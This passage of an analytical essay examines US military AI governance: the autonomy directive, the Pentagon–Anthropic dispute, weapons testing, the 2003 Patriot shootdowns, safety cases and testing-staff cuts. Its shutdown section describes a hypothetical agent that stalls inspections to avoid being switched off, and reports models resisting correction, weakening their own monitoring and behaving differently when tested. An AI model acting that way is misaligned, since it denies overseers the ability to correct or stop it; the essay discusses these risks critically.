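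The department revised the directive in January 2023. The new version refers to the 2020 principles and keeps the rule that commanders and operators must act with appropriate care (Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters the changes were "relatively minor". He also said that the directive bans no particular weapon and does not cover laboratory work, early prototypes or field experiments (Breaking Defense). It does not cover unarmed systems either. The Board had noted that the Navy's Sea Hunter, a crewless ship for tracking submarines, needed no senior review because it carried no weapons.

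It is hard to know how strictly officials applied the rules. The revision set up a working group to support the senior reviews, but DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department was unwilling to discuss those reviews.

### Which rules still apply

The 2023 directive is probably still in force, though perhaps not for much longer. The Congressional Research Service (2026) treated it as current policy in March. In June, President Trump ordered the department to update it by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No new version seems to have appeared by early December.

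*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reported that the same presidential memorandum ordered a sweeping revision of Biden-era limits on military AI. That revision puts the 2022 pathway in doubt. The 2020 principles probably keep some formal weight, because they date from Trump's first term and the directive still refers to them. But they have had less visible effect lately than an instruction Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave in January 2026, as the department adopted a new AI strategy that emphasised speed. He told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.

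Congress may also act. In June a Senate draft of the annual defence bill would have turned some of the directive's testing rules into law and required the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons.

The directive requires appropriate human judgement, which US diplomats have said will vary with the weapon and the situation, and it provides for approving weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. It does not require a human operator to be in the loop, although a defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, one "has always been in the loop".

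### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a court opinion to summarise what happened next. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

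The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. The department relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely.

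As part of Anthropic's case, Amodei made the engineering argument that current AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule out such weapons for the future. The department answered, in effect, that a supplier should not decide this. Its official told NOTUS that operators and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully.

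This answer settles who is responsible but not whether the software works. A commander may have full legal authority to use a weapon that hits the wrong target one time in ten. "Reliable" in the 2020 sense depends on defined uses, which the phrase "any lawful use" does not provide.

The two can coexist, since an army can buy a truck for any lawful use and still test it before turning it into an ambulance. But if the seller drops its restrictions, the buyer has to define and test each new use itself, which may be difficult without the developer's knowledge of how it trained the model. Horowitz was fairly relaxed about changes to the directive because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong reason to avoid weapons that fail in battle, but less reason to notice when a weapon that otherwise works well occasionally kills the wrong people.

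The principle also means that if Anthropic, as the seller, objects on grounds of reliability, it should be able to specify what a model would have to do, and under what conditions, to overcome the objection. Otherwise its prohibition amounts to a judgement about which weapons should exist, which the company may be entitled to make but which test results could not settle. Anthropic's claim is still plausible, because its models are general-purpose and nobody has publicly shown that one can choose targets safely against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

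A reliable model would not be enough either. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It is unclear whether AI had any part in choosing the target, but a perfectly reliable program could make the same mistake with the same data.

### Whether the operator can switch it off

The "governable" principle depends on the third assumption of the engineering models, that someone with authority can stop the system before harm spreads. That requires an off switch and someone who realises in time that they should use it. They must also be able to manage without the system, and the system must not interfere with the shutdown.

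Operators cannot always switch off a weapon. A missile may be impossible to recall after launch, and a drone may lose contact with its operator. Commercial AI also raises the question of who is allowed to switch it off. Trump's June memorandum bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). The rule protects commanders from a supplier turning off software during a battle, but it also means that a developer who discovers a dangerous fault has to persuade the military to shut the model down.

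Stopping a weapon in time is harder. If an autonomous weapon attacks a target every two seconds, and its operator needs half a minute to recognise a mistake and stop it, the weapon will attack 15 targets first. An automatic cut-off could react sooner, but only to warning signs its designers had anticipated. It could also stop the weapon at the wrong moment. If a drone shuts down whenever it loses its radio link, for example, the enemy can disable it with a jammer. This is the always/never dilemma again, and armies at war will often give priority to weapons always working when needed.

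A military may feel unable to turn off an AI system even with a working switch and plenty of warning. Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The Pentagon had by then decided that Claude was unacceptable, or was about to, yet its removal order still allowed up to 180 days. Replacing a supplier is more complicated than stopping a malfunction, but the order still suggests that a large organisation is slow to give up software it depends on every day. The dependence is likely to grow. In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for organising it (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A commander whose defences rely on AI will want strong evidence of a fault before turning it off, since the enemy may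 attack while it is off.

Engineers can reduce all three problems with familiar remedies, such as backup radio links, faster alarms and regular practice at fighting without AI. But these remedies depend on the system being indifferent to shutdown. A system that pursues a goal may not be indifferent, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it usually cannot achieve the goal once it is off. For instance, an AI agent that manages fuel supplies will deliver less fuel if somebody shuts it down for inspection. It might therefore schedule urgent deliveries whenever an inspection is due, so that its operators keep postponing the inspection. The operators would see no disobedience and might conclude that the agent was too useful to turn off.

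Evidence that current models can behave in roughly this way comes mainly from staged tests, in which some have resisted correction. In October 2026, OpenAI also described agents that had weakened their own monitoring during real work. The 2020 principles call for deactivating systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior", but overseers would have no reason to deactivate a system that behaves well whenever they are watching. If they did decide to deactivate it, they would need a method that works without the system's cooperation, such as cutting its power and network connections through controls that the system cannot change.

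## Military testing and what it can certify

Operators would need an off switch less often if testers found a system's faults before it reached the field. The Defense Department calls that work TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Each word names a different job, though officials tend to treat the four as a single term.

Suppose the Army wants a drone that spots mobile missile launchers in its video and flags them for an analyst. In a test, engineers show the drone's image classifier a thousand pictures of launchers and record its answers. Evaluation means judging what those results mean in practice. Missing 40 launchers might matter a great deal, but might not if satellites are also looking for them. Verification means checking the classifier against its written requirement, such as finding 95 per cent of launchers in daylight from a height of 3,000 metres. Validation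 means checking whether a drone that meets the requirement does the job the Army wanted it for. A drone that passes verification in this example could still be useless if the enemy moves its launchers only at night.

### From requirement to fielding

The office that manages the drone programme begins with a master plan, which sets performance thresholds and the points at which officials decide whether to continue. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, divides the pictures into four sets. The contractor then trains the classifier on one set and adjusts its settings with another, which machine-learning engineers call validation data. The contractor shares a third set with the testers so that both measure the finished classifier in the same way. The testers keep the fourth set, which includes unfamiliar scenes and faulty images. The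 contractor never sees this set, so it cannot tune the classifier to pass.

In developmental testing, engineers check the drone against the technical requirements in the contract. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers fly it in conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of AI testing in the Air Force, explains that a system that fails either stage goes back for more development. A system that passes goes to a first unit and may need several more years to reach full capability, when testing traditionally ends.

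Officials use this vocabulary partly because people, money and laws already support it. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), it was responding to concerns that the armed services were not testing their weapons adequately. DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* explains that federal law also requires live-fire tests of many weapons and that DOT&E approves the plans for them. An official can act more easily on an adviser's observation that a drone's master plan includes no flights over snow than on a warning that the drone may behave unpredictably, because somebody has to sign the plan.

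The same vocabulary limits what officials look for. The manual tells testers to assess system safety, giving "AI accidents, mistakes, or misuse" as examples, and to consider the five principles of 2020. A tester could follow these instructions carefully without asking whether a system had acquired a goal of its own.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot took the radar for an enemy system and fired on it. The Patriot did well at its intended job of stopping ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, counted nine missiles engaged, with eight clear successes and one probable success. Adding the two friendly aircraft makes eleven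 engagements, nearly one in five of which were against friendly aircraft.

The first victim was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot's software classified objects partly by how they flew and partly by whether they answered an electronic "friend or foe" signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they had to cover the many types used worldwide. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado met those criteria as it descended. Its friend-or-foe equipment did not reply, probably because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified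 the aircraft as its path changed.

Ground staff had tested the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment before the engines started, and it had worked. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended checking it again after take-off.

Army commanders then tried to add a human check by keeping the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until somebody had taken a second look. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, describes how this failed in early April. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

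The Patriot had been tested for a different kind of war from the one it fought in Iraq. The Defense Science Board thought its largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were some 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a false alarm would have been a minor concern. The Patriot could therefore meet a requirement to destroy missiles and still be unsuitable for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The false track would also have been hard to foresee. *Machine Failing* attributes it to Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft.

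But poor testing explains only part of what happened. The friend-or-foe system had already performed badly in many training exercises, yet the Army took it to war anyway, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. Hawley adds that similar incidents had occurred in the Patriot's operational tests. By the time such tests take place, he argues, the design is nearly finished and a programme rarely has the time or money to change it.

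### How many clean trials are enough

Even if the Army had been determined to act on every result, it would have struggled to show that such shootdowns were rare enough. Suppose a system fails each trial independently with the same small probability *p*. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*), which drops to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. So if testers see no failures in *n* trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For the drone, as for a warhead's safeguards, 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim that the rate is below one in 1,000. If one trial fails, testers need about 4,700 trials in all to support the same claim.

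In Iraq the Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. To show beforehand that the rate was lower than that, the Army would have had to send about 60,000 friendly flights past its batteries without a shootdown, more than the coalition flew in the war.

Demonstrating the airliner standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of flight without a catastrophic failure. A thousand drones flying day and night would need over 340 years to log them. Warhead designers could rely instead on the physics of their safeguards, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how an image classifier fails.

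The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that testers cannot use the result of one to predict the result of another. A drone that circles a truck for two minutes may record 3,000 frames of video. If the classifier gets the first frame right, it will probably get most of the others right, so the testers learn little more than they would from one picture. Testing a hundred drones with the same software over the same valley creates a similar problem.

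Testing in representative conditions matters just as much. If the 3,000 clean trials all took place in the desert, they support an error rate below one in 1,000 only for the desert. Suppose the Army then takes the drone to a country where one sighting in ten involves snow, and the classifier gets a fifth of those wrong. Its overall error rate is then at least 2 per cent, twenty times the upper limit that the tests seemed to establish.

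The people in a test also have to be representative. In 1988 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on tests of Aegis, the Navy's automated ship-defence system. *Machine Failing* says crews in those tests could guess when an attack was coming because other aircraft left the area first. The simulated threats also came from a predictable direction. A crew that expects an attack within minutes is much more alert than one in a real war. One general described Patriot duty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", according to Hawley.

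Tests are much better at finding faults than at proving that faults are rare. A few flights towards a Patriot battery with the friend-or-foe equipment switched off might have exposed the danger to the Tornado. Testers who look for faults in this way can find a serious one in an afternoon, but their results are little help in estimating how often it will occur in use, because they chose the conditions to provoke it.

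### Why learned systems are harder to test

Engineers write the rules of conventional software and can read them afterwards. A learned classifier gets its rules from patterns in thousands of pictures, and nobody can fully specify what it should do. The Army can require it to find 95 per cent of launchers, but cannot list every way a launcher might look under netting, half behind a barn or with its front end blown off. Testers therefore have to sample from those possibilities, and they may miss an important one.

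Military tests will certainly leave out some of the conditions an AI system meets in the field. The National Academies' study treats it as certain that fielded systems will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. In war, the enemy creates some of these conditions by adapting. Once drones have destroyed a few launchers, the surviving crews will change their camouflage, and last year's test pictures become less representative.

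Developers can retrain the classifier on new pictures, but the 3,000 clean trials tested only the old version. If the contractor updates the classifier every month and the Army wants the same assurance each time, the testers need 100 new independent trials a day. They can save work by reusing old pictures, which will show whether the update has broken something that used to work. But if developers see the results repeatedly, they will gradually fit the classifier to those pictures. The manual therefore calls for the testers' private set to keep growing.

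The National Academies' study found that in 2023 the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and maintaining AI. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this." The study recommended replacing the separate stages of developmental and operational testing with continuous testing and retraining, as driverless car companies do. Units near the front would find that difficult because they often lack a fast data link to the engineers at home.

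Department of Defense guidance has since moved in that direction. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends testing for emergent behaviour, which appears only when the parts of a system work together, and for calibrated trust, which means that operators rely on a system about as much as is warranted. The rules for buying weapons have changed less. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO, formerly the General Accounting Office) compared the department's test policies with good practice in product development, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. It found these practices largely missing from the rules for the two purchasing routes that account for most spending on weapon systems.

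General-purpose models are even harder to test than the launcher classifier, which has only one task. Officers may use the same language model to summarise reports, write software and rank targets. Three thousand good summaries are very little evidence that it ranks targets well, and for many requests there is no agreed way to tell a failure from a success. The 2024 manual, as issued, does not apply to generative AI or to systems that learn by trial and error. The plan was to add them when test procedures matured. Claude was reportedly in use in the war with Iran little more than a year later.

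### Safety cases

If nobody can run enough trials, developers can try to show that a system is safe by combining several kinds of evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. A Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on autonomous systems recommends the closely related "assurance case" alongside simulation, adversarial testing and runtime assurance, in which a simpler system monitors the complicated one and limits what it can do.

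A safety case for the drone might begin with the claim that, on daylight flights over desert roads, fewer than one in 100,000 sightings of a civilian truck will lead to an attack on it. Three smaller claims would support this one.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier mistakes fewer than one civilian truck in 1,000 for a launcher | No mistakes in 3,000 independent sightings | All the sightings came from one region |
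| The analyst catches at least 99 in 100 of those mistakes | The analyst caught all 300 false alarms that testers planted | The planted false alarms were easier to spot than real ones |
| The drone sends no alerts outside the conditions of the tests | The software blocked every alert in trials at night and in snow | The software does not recognise a sandstorm |

Multiplying the first two rates gives one in 100,000. The developers have 95 per cent confidence in each rate, so they can be at least 90 per cent confident that both hold. Their 3,300 trials support a claim that would otherwise have needed about 300,000.

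A good reviewer would question the multiplication, which is valid only if the analyst catches the classifier's real mistakes as often as the planted ones. A truck that fools the classifier, such as a tanker with a long round tank, may look like a launcher to a person too. If the analyst catches only half of the real mistakes, the rate is one in 2,000, fifty times worse than claimed. The testers cannot easily check how many the analyst would catch, because the classifier made no mistakes in 3,000 trials and they have no real ones to show the analyst. They would have to search for trucks that fool the classifier.

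A safety case is meant to make that sort of criticism possible. It sets out the assumptions so that somebody outside the project can challenge them one by one. The reviewer could not have learned from a test report with 3,000 successes that the Army was relying on the analyst.

The people who write a safety case usually work for the developer and want to conclude that the system is safe. Leveson, who distinguished reliability from safety, has warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40 per cent of the hazards they identified unresolved.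 The safety case made the aircraft look safer than it was, and officials might have been more careful without it.

Leveson recommends that engineers try to show that the system is dangerous. A customer could also pay a separate team to write the opposing case. Neither remedy helps much with frequent updates, since each new version of the classifier could undermine any of the claims in the table. Both need experienced people who do not work for the developer.

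### Fewer independent testers

The Pentagon had fewer testing staff in 2026 than two years earlier. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E, the office that oversees the Pentagon's operational testing. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions." Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

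According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's authorised civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. (Breaking Defense gives a starting figure of 126.) Its oversight list shrank from 265 weapon programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list because the department had cancelled or merged them, so the fall overstates the loss of oversight.

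The remaining staff told GAO that they had too many programmes to oversee, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They have an interest in saying this, but GAO also found that a halt to a support contract had disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of these programmes.

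The armed services still run their own tests. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reports former officials as saying that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. The Army had known about the Patriot's friend-or-foe problem and tolerated it, which is a good argument for a second opinion. But DOT&E had existed for twenty years by then, and the problem still had not been fixed.

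Outsiders can now check less of this themselves. In August 2026 Warren and another Democrat, Representative Donald Norcross, complained that DOT&E had removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 was also short of staff, with only three of its ten authorised positions filled by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). So while the department was adopting AI faster, it had fewer people to judge whether the tests resembled the wars it might fight.

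### When a test predicts use

All of this work depends on the fourth assumption of the engineering models, that behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary failures if the system, its surroundings and its operators stay roughly as they were in the test. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment changed between the check on the ground and the flight home. The Patriot's surroundings changed from a missile attack to a sky full of friendly aircraft. Operators change too. Hawley found that long periods without trouble make crews complacent, so a system can become more dangerous even if its software stays the same.

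Testers can do something about each of these changes. They can repeat a check closer to the moment of use, add friendly aircraft to the exercise or surprise the crew. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its Patriot training, and it teaches crews to question the system's output. These methods work because an ordinary fault does not depend on whether anyone is looking for it. A classifier that cannot recognise launchers in snow will fail in a snowy test as readily as in snowy combat. Faults may not show up as reliably when testing the AI agents that have behaved differently when they recognised a test.

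Field use can also provide evidence that the tests could not. If a drone makes 200 independent sightings a day, it will match the 3,000 trials in its test in 15 days, under the conditions that matter. But a sighting counts as a trial only if somebody finds out what the object actually was. If the drone mistakenly flags a water tanker as a launcher, an analyst who looks closely will often notice the error. If the drone flies over a launcher and flags nothing, the analyst has no reason to look, and the Army may learn of the mistake only when the launcher fires.

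## The argument that safety makes adoption possible

Thorough testing takes time and money from people who want new equipment quickly. Supporters of testing often answer that it will get the equipment into service sooner. Their argument has five steps:

1. Commanders will not use a system they do not trust.
2. Their trust should rest on evidence that the system works.
3. Gathering that evidence costs money.
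4. Spending on reliability therefore speeds adoption.
5. Faster adoption helps a country to win its competition with rivals.

An official can accept the argument without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe, which makes it convenient for people who brief governments. The second step is a judgement about how people should behave, while the other steps are claims about the world. Only the third is hard to dispute.

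### Testing as a way to move faster

*Building Trust Through Testing*, an October 2020 report by Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz, argued that a strong system for testing machine learning would increase trust in it and so speed up its deployment. Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, ran WestExec Advisors, a Washington consultancy. Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, became director of national intelligence three months after the report appeared. The report's opening lines, as quoted in WestExec's *Michèle Flournoy co-authors report with Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz*, set the subject in an age of "resurgent great power competition".

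The Pentagon had built its testing system for hardware and conventional software, and its testers often lacked suitable data for checking machine learning. The report made 11 recommendations, according to the *ONLINE Issues* page of ITEA, the professional association for military testers. Flournoy and her colleagues wanted a body in the defense secretary's office to coordinate the work of the armed services, and more money for research on the technical problems of testing. They also asked for more specialist staff, common standards with industry, and more teams to attack systems in search of faults. They recommended that soldiers and machines train and qualify together, because a good classifier can still perform badly if its operator misunderstands it.

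Richard Danzig led the panel at the report's launch, according to CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*. Two years earlier, he had warned that pursuing technological superiority probably makes accidents more likely. Because the report addressed both testing and speed, it could win support from people who shared his worry as well as from people who wanted AI in the field quickly.

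The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, took up the argument in its final report in March 2021. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, who also led the Defense Innovation Board. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, NSCAI's summary of one chapter, predicted that if AI systems routinely failed or behaved unpredictably with serious consequences, leaders and operators would avoid them, Congress would refuse to fund them, and the public would turn against them.

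The chapter covered five areas: robust and reliable AI, teamwork between people and machines, testing, leadership, and accountability. It called for more federal research on robustness, standards and measurement tools from NIST, and a senior official in each important agency to be responsible for these matters. The commissioners did not want to wait for perfect systems. They wrote that acceptable performance often depends on a decision to accept some risk. Elsewhere in the report, they urged the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

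Officials and researchers adopted the phrase "justified confidence." The National Academies held a three-day workshop on the subject for the Army in September 2022, and *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) records it. A speaker quoted in MeriTalk's *Feds Offer Recommendations on Scaling AI* called justified confidence "the critical issue" for getting AI into wide use.

### Does trust depend on evidence?

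The first step of the argument has some good support from a case in which engineering and evidence led pilots to trust and use a safety system. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with software that takes control from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground. Pilots had reason to be wary of software that could seize the controls during a dogfight. A 2016 study of test pilots by Joseph Lyons and colleagues found that their trust depended on the software rarely intervening without cause, on it pulling up much as a pilot would, and on training that demonstrated its reliability. The software has since saved more than ten pilots.

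But people also trust machines without good evidence. The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system because they had been trained to, although it had made similar mistakes in tests. This is a problem for the whole argument, because if confidence speeds adoption, unjustified confidence will speed it just as well, and an advertising campaign or a general's order can produce that with less effort than 3,000 clean trials. When the commission wrote "justified", it was stating what it wanted from commanders, not describing how they usually decide.

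The fourth step is harder to check. The National Academies found in 2023 that the Air Force had been slow to adopt AI and had made limited use of it. Commanders' distrust of the technology could explain this, but so could slow purchasing, poor data and a shortage of engineers. A good test would compare similar units given different amounts of evidence about the same system, but nobody seems to have published one. The fifth step depends on an early lead lasting, whereas Danzig expected rivals to acquire the same technology soon afterwards.

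### From the 2024 memorandum to the 2026 strategy

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 put the argument into policy. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, summarises it as directing the government to lead the development of safe AI and use AI for national security. It directed the federal AI Safety Institute to test new models with their developers. A companion framework required agencies to assess risks and test systems before using them for high-impact purposes. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech on the day the memorandum was released that such safeguards would help agencies move faster, because "uncertainty breeds caution".

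The Trump administration kept part of this reasoning in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer, and that this makes AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It proposed research on interpretability (finding out how a model reaches its outputs), control and robustness so that the government could use AI more fully. It blamed distrust for part of the slow adoption in fields such as health care, but it also treated much existing oversight as an obstacle. The plan's text, published as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), told the Federal Trade Commission to review its past investigations and orders for anything that might "unduly burden AI innovation".

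In the department's AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the barriers to adoption, whereas Flournoy and her colleagues had presented testing as the way to speed it up. He judged moving too slowly to be more dangerous than imperfect alignment. An official who believes this can still want reliable weapons, but has little reason to delay one for more evidence that it is reliable.

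President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, which replaced Biden's, contains both views. Its first aim is adoption "without delay", and its third is assurance, meaning that systems should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also directs defence and intelligence officials to draft standard testing methods within 120 days and to plan a test range for AI, if Congress provides the money. These measures are close to what the 2020 report recommended.

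The memorandum's language of trust, however, concerns the supply of a tool more than its behaviour. It promises the military "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most". After the quarrel with Anthropic, the White House was worried that a supplier might switch a model off. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that Biden's memorandum had "burdened" adoption.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the new memorandum dropped several layers of review before deployment, and that it treats speed and safety as parallel processes instead of "sequential gates". A bad test result keeps a system out of service if testing is a gate, but if testing runs alongside deployment, units may already depend on the system when the result arrives, and somebody has to persuade them to give it up.

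### The White House accord

By September 2026, the same argument was being made to customers and voters as well as commanders. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), they declared each company responsible for the safety of its own technology and for earning the trust of its customers and the public. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for SpaceX's xAI.

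Huang said at the signing that "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg likewise spoke of building public confidence that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Amodei called the accord only "a start".

The accord has four layers of control but originally had no deadlines. Administration officials and the companies agreed to the first ones on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

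| Layer | First deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that problems are fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
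| An independent committee of the company's board | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The controls are supposed to keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. The accord therefore covers more than ordinary reliability, because a model could do its assigned job perfectly and still hack another system.

The promises are voluntary, and Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor or what makes one independent. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or leave its worst risks out of the audit. Desai's own firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but her objection is sound. Customers need to know what the auditor examined if the audit is meant to justify their trust. A company has good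 reason to buy the least demanding audit if a signed report is enough to win that trust.

### Adopting first

Recent events count heavily against the claim that officials will wait for evidence. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks. Its 2024 manual on operational testing did not yet cover generative AI when it was published, and in 2025 Hegseth cut back the office that oversees such tests. If commanders saw testing as the quickest route to new weapons, they would presumably want more testers. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* instead describes repeated efforts to weaken or abolish the office in the decades since Congress created it. The civil liberties group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the June memorandum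 merely "pays lip service" to legal safeguards while speeding deployment.

Supporters of the argument can reply that having access to a model is different from relying on it. An officer with a language model on a classified network may use it only to shorten memos, and may want much better evidence before letting it choose targets. Claude's reported part in the war with Iran weakens this reply, although the public does not know how closely people checked its work.

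Senator Mark Warner, who proposed the AI Risk Board, has argued instead that a serious incident could halt innovation. On this view, testing is worthwhile even though officials will adopt untested AI today, because one disaster could delay them longer than the testing would have.

Past accidents give his claim partial support. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after its second crash. In October 2023 a driverless taxi made by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials believed it had withheld information, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis the following year. But other airliners kept flying, and Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept carrying passengers. The AI incidents of 2026 did not stop even the companies responsible. Basu describes the accord, a one-page promise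 of self-regulation, as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

A company might not act to prevent a disaster even if the disaster would halt every company in the industry. If one of six companies spent three months on tests that cut the risk of an industry-wide, 20-month shutdown by ten percentage points, the tests would save each company two months on average, or twelve months in total. But the company running the tests would lose three months to gain two, so it has a reason to skip them. A rule that applied to all six could solve this problem, which makes Warner's warning a better argument for regulation than for leaving each company to protect its own interests.

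### Safer parts for a faster race

Even if spending on reliability does everything its supporters hope for, it may add to the danger that Danzig described, because methods for making AI more dependable often make it more capable too. In 2022, for example, OpenAI trained language models on people's judgements of their answers so that the models would follow instructions better. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The technique had come partly from alignment research, and it helped make ChatGPT popular with millions of people. ChatGPT's success drew more money and competitors into the field.

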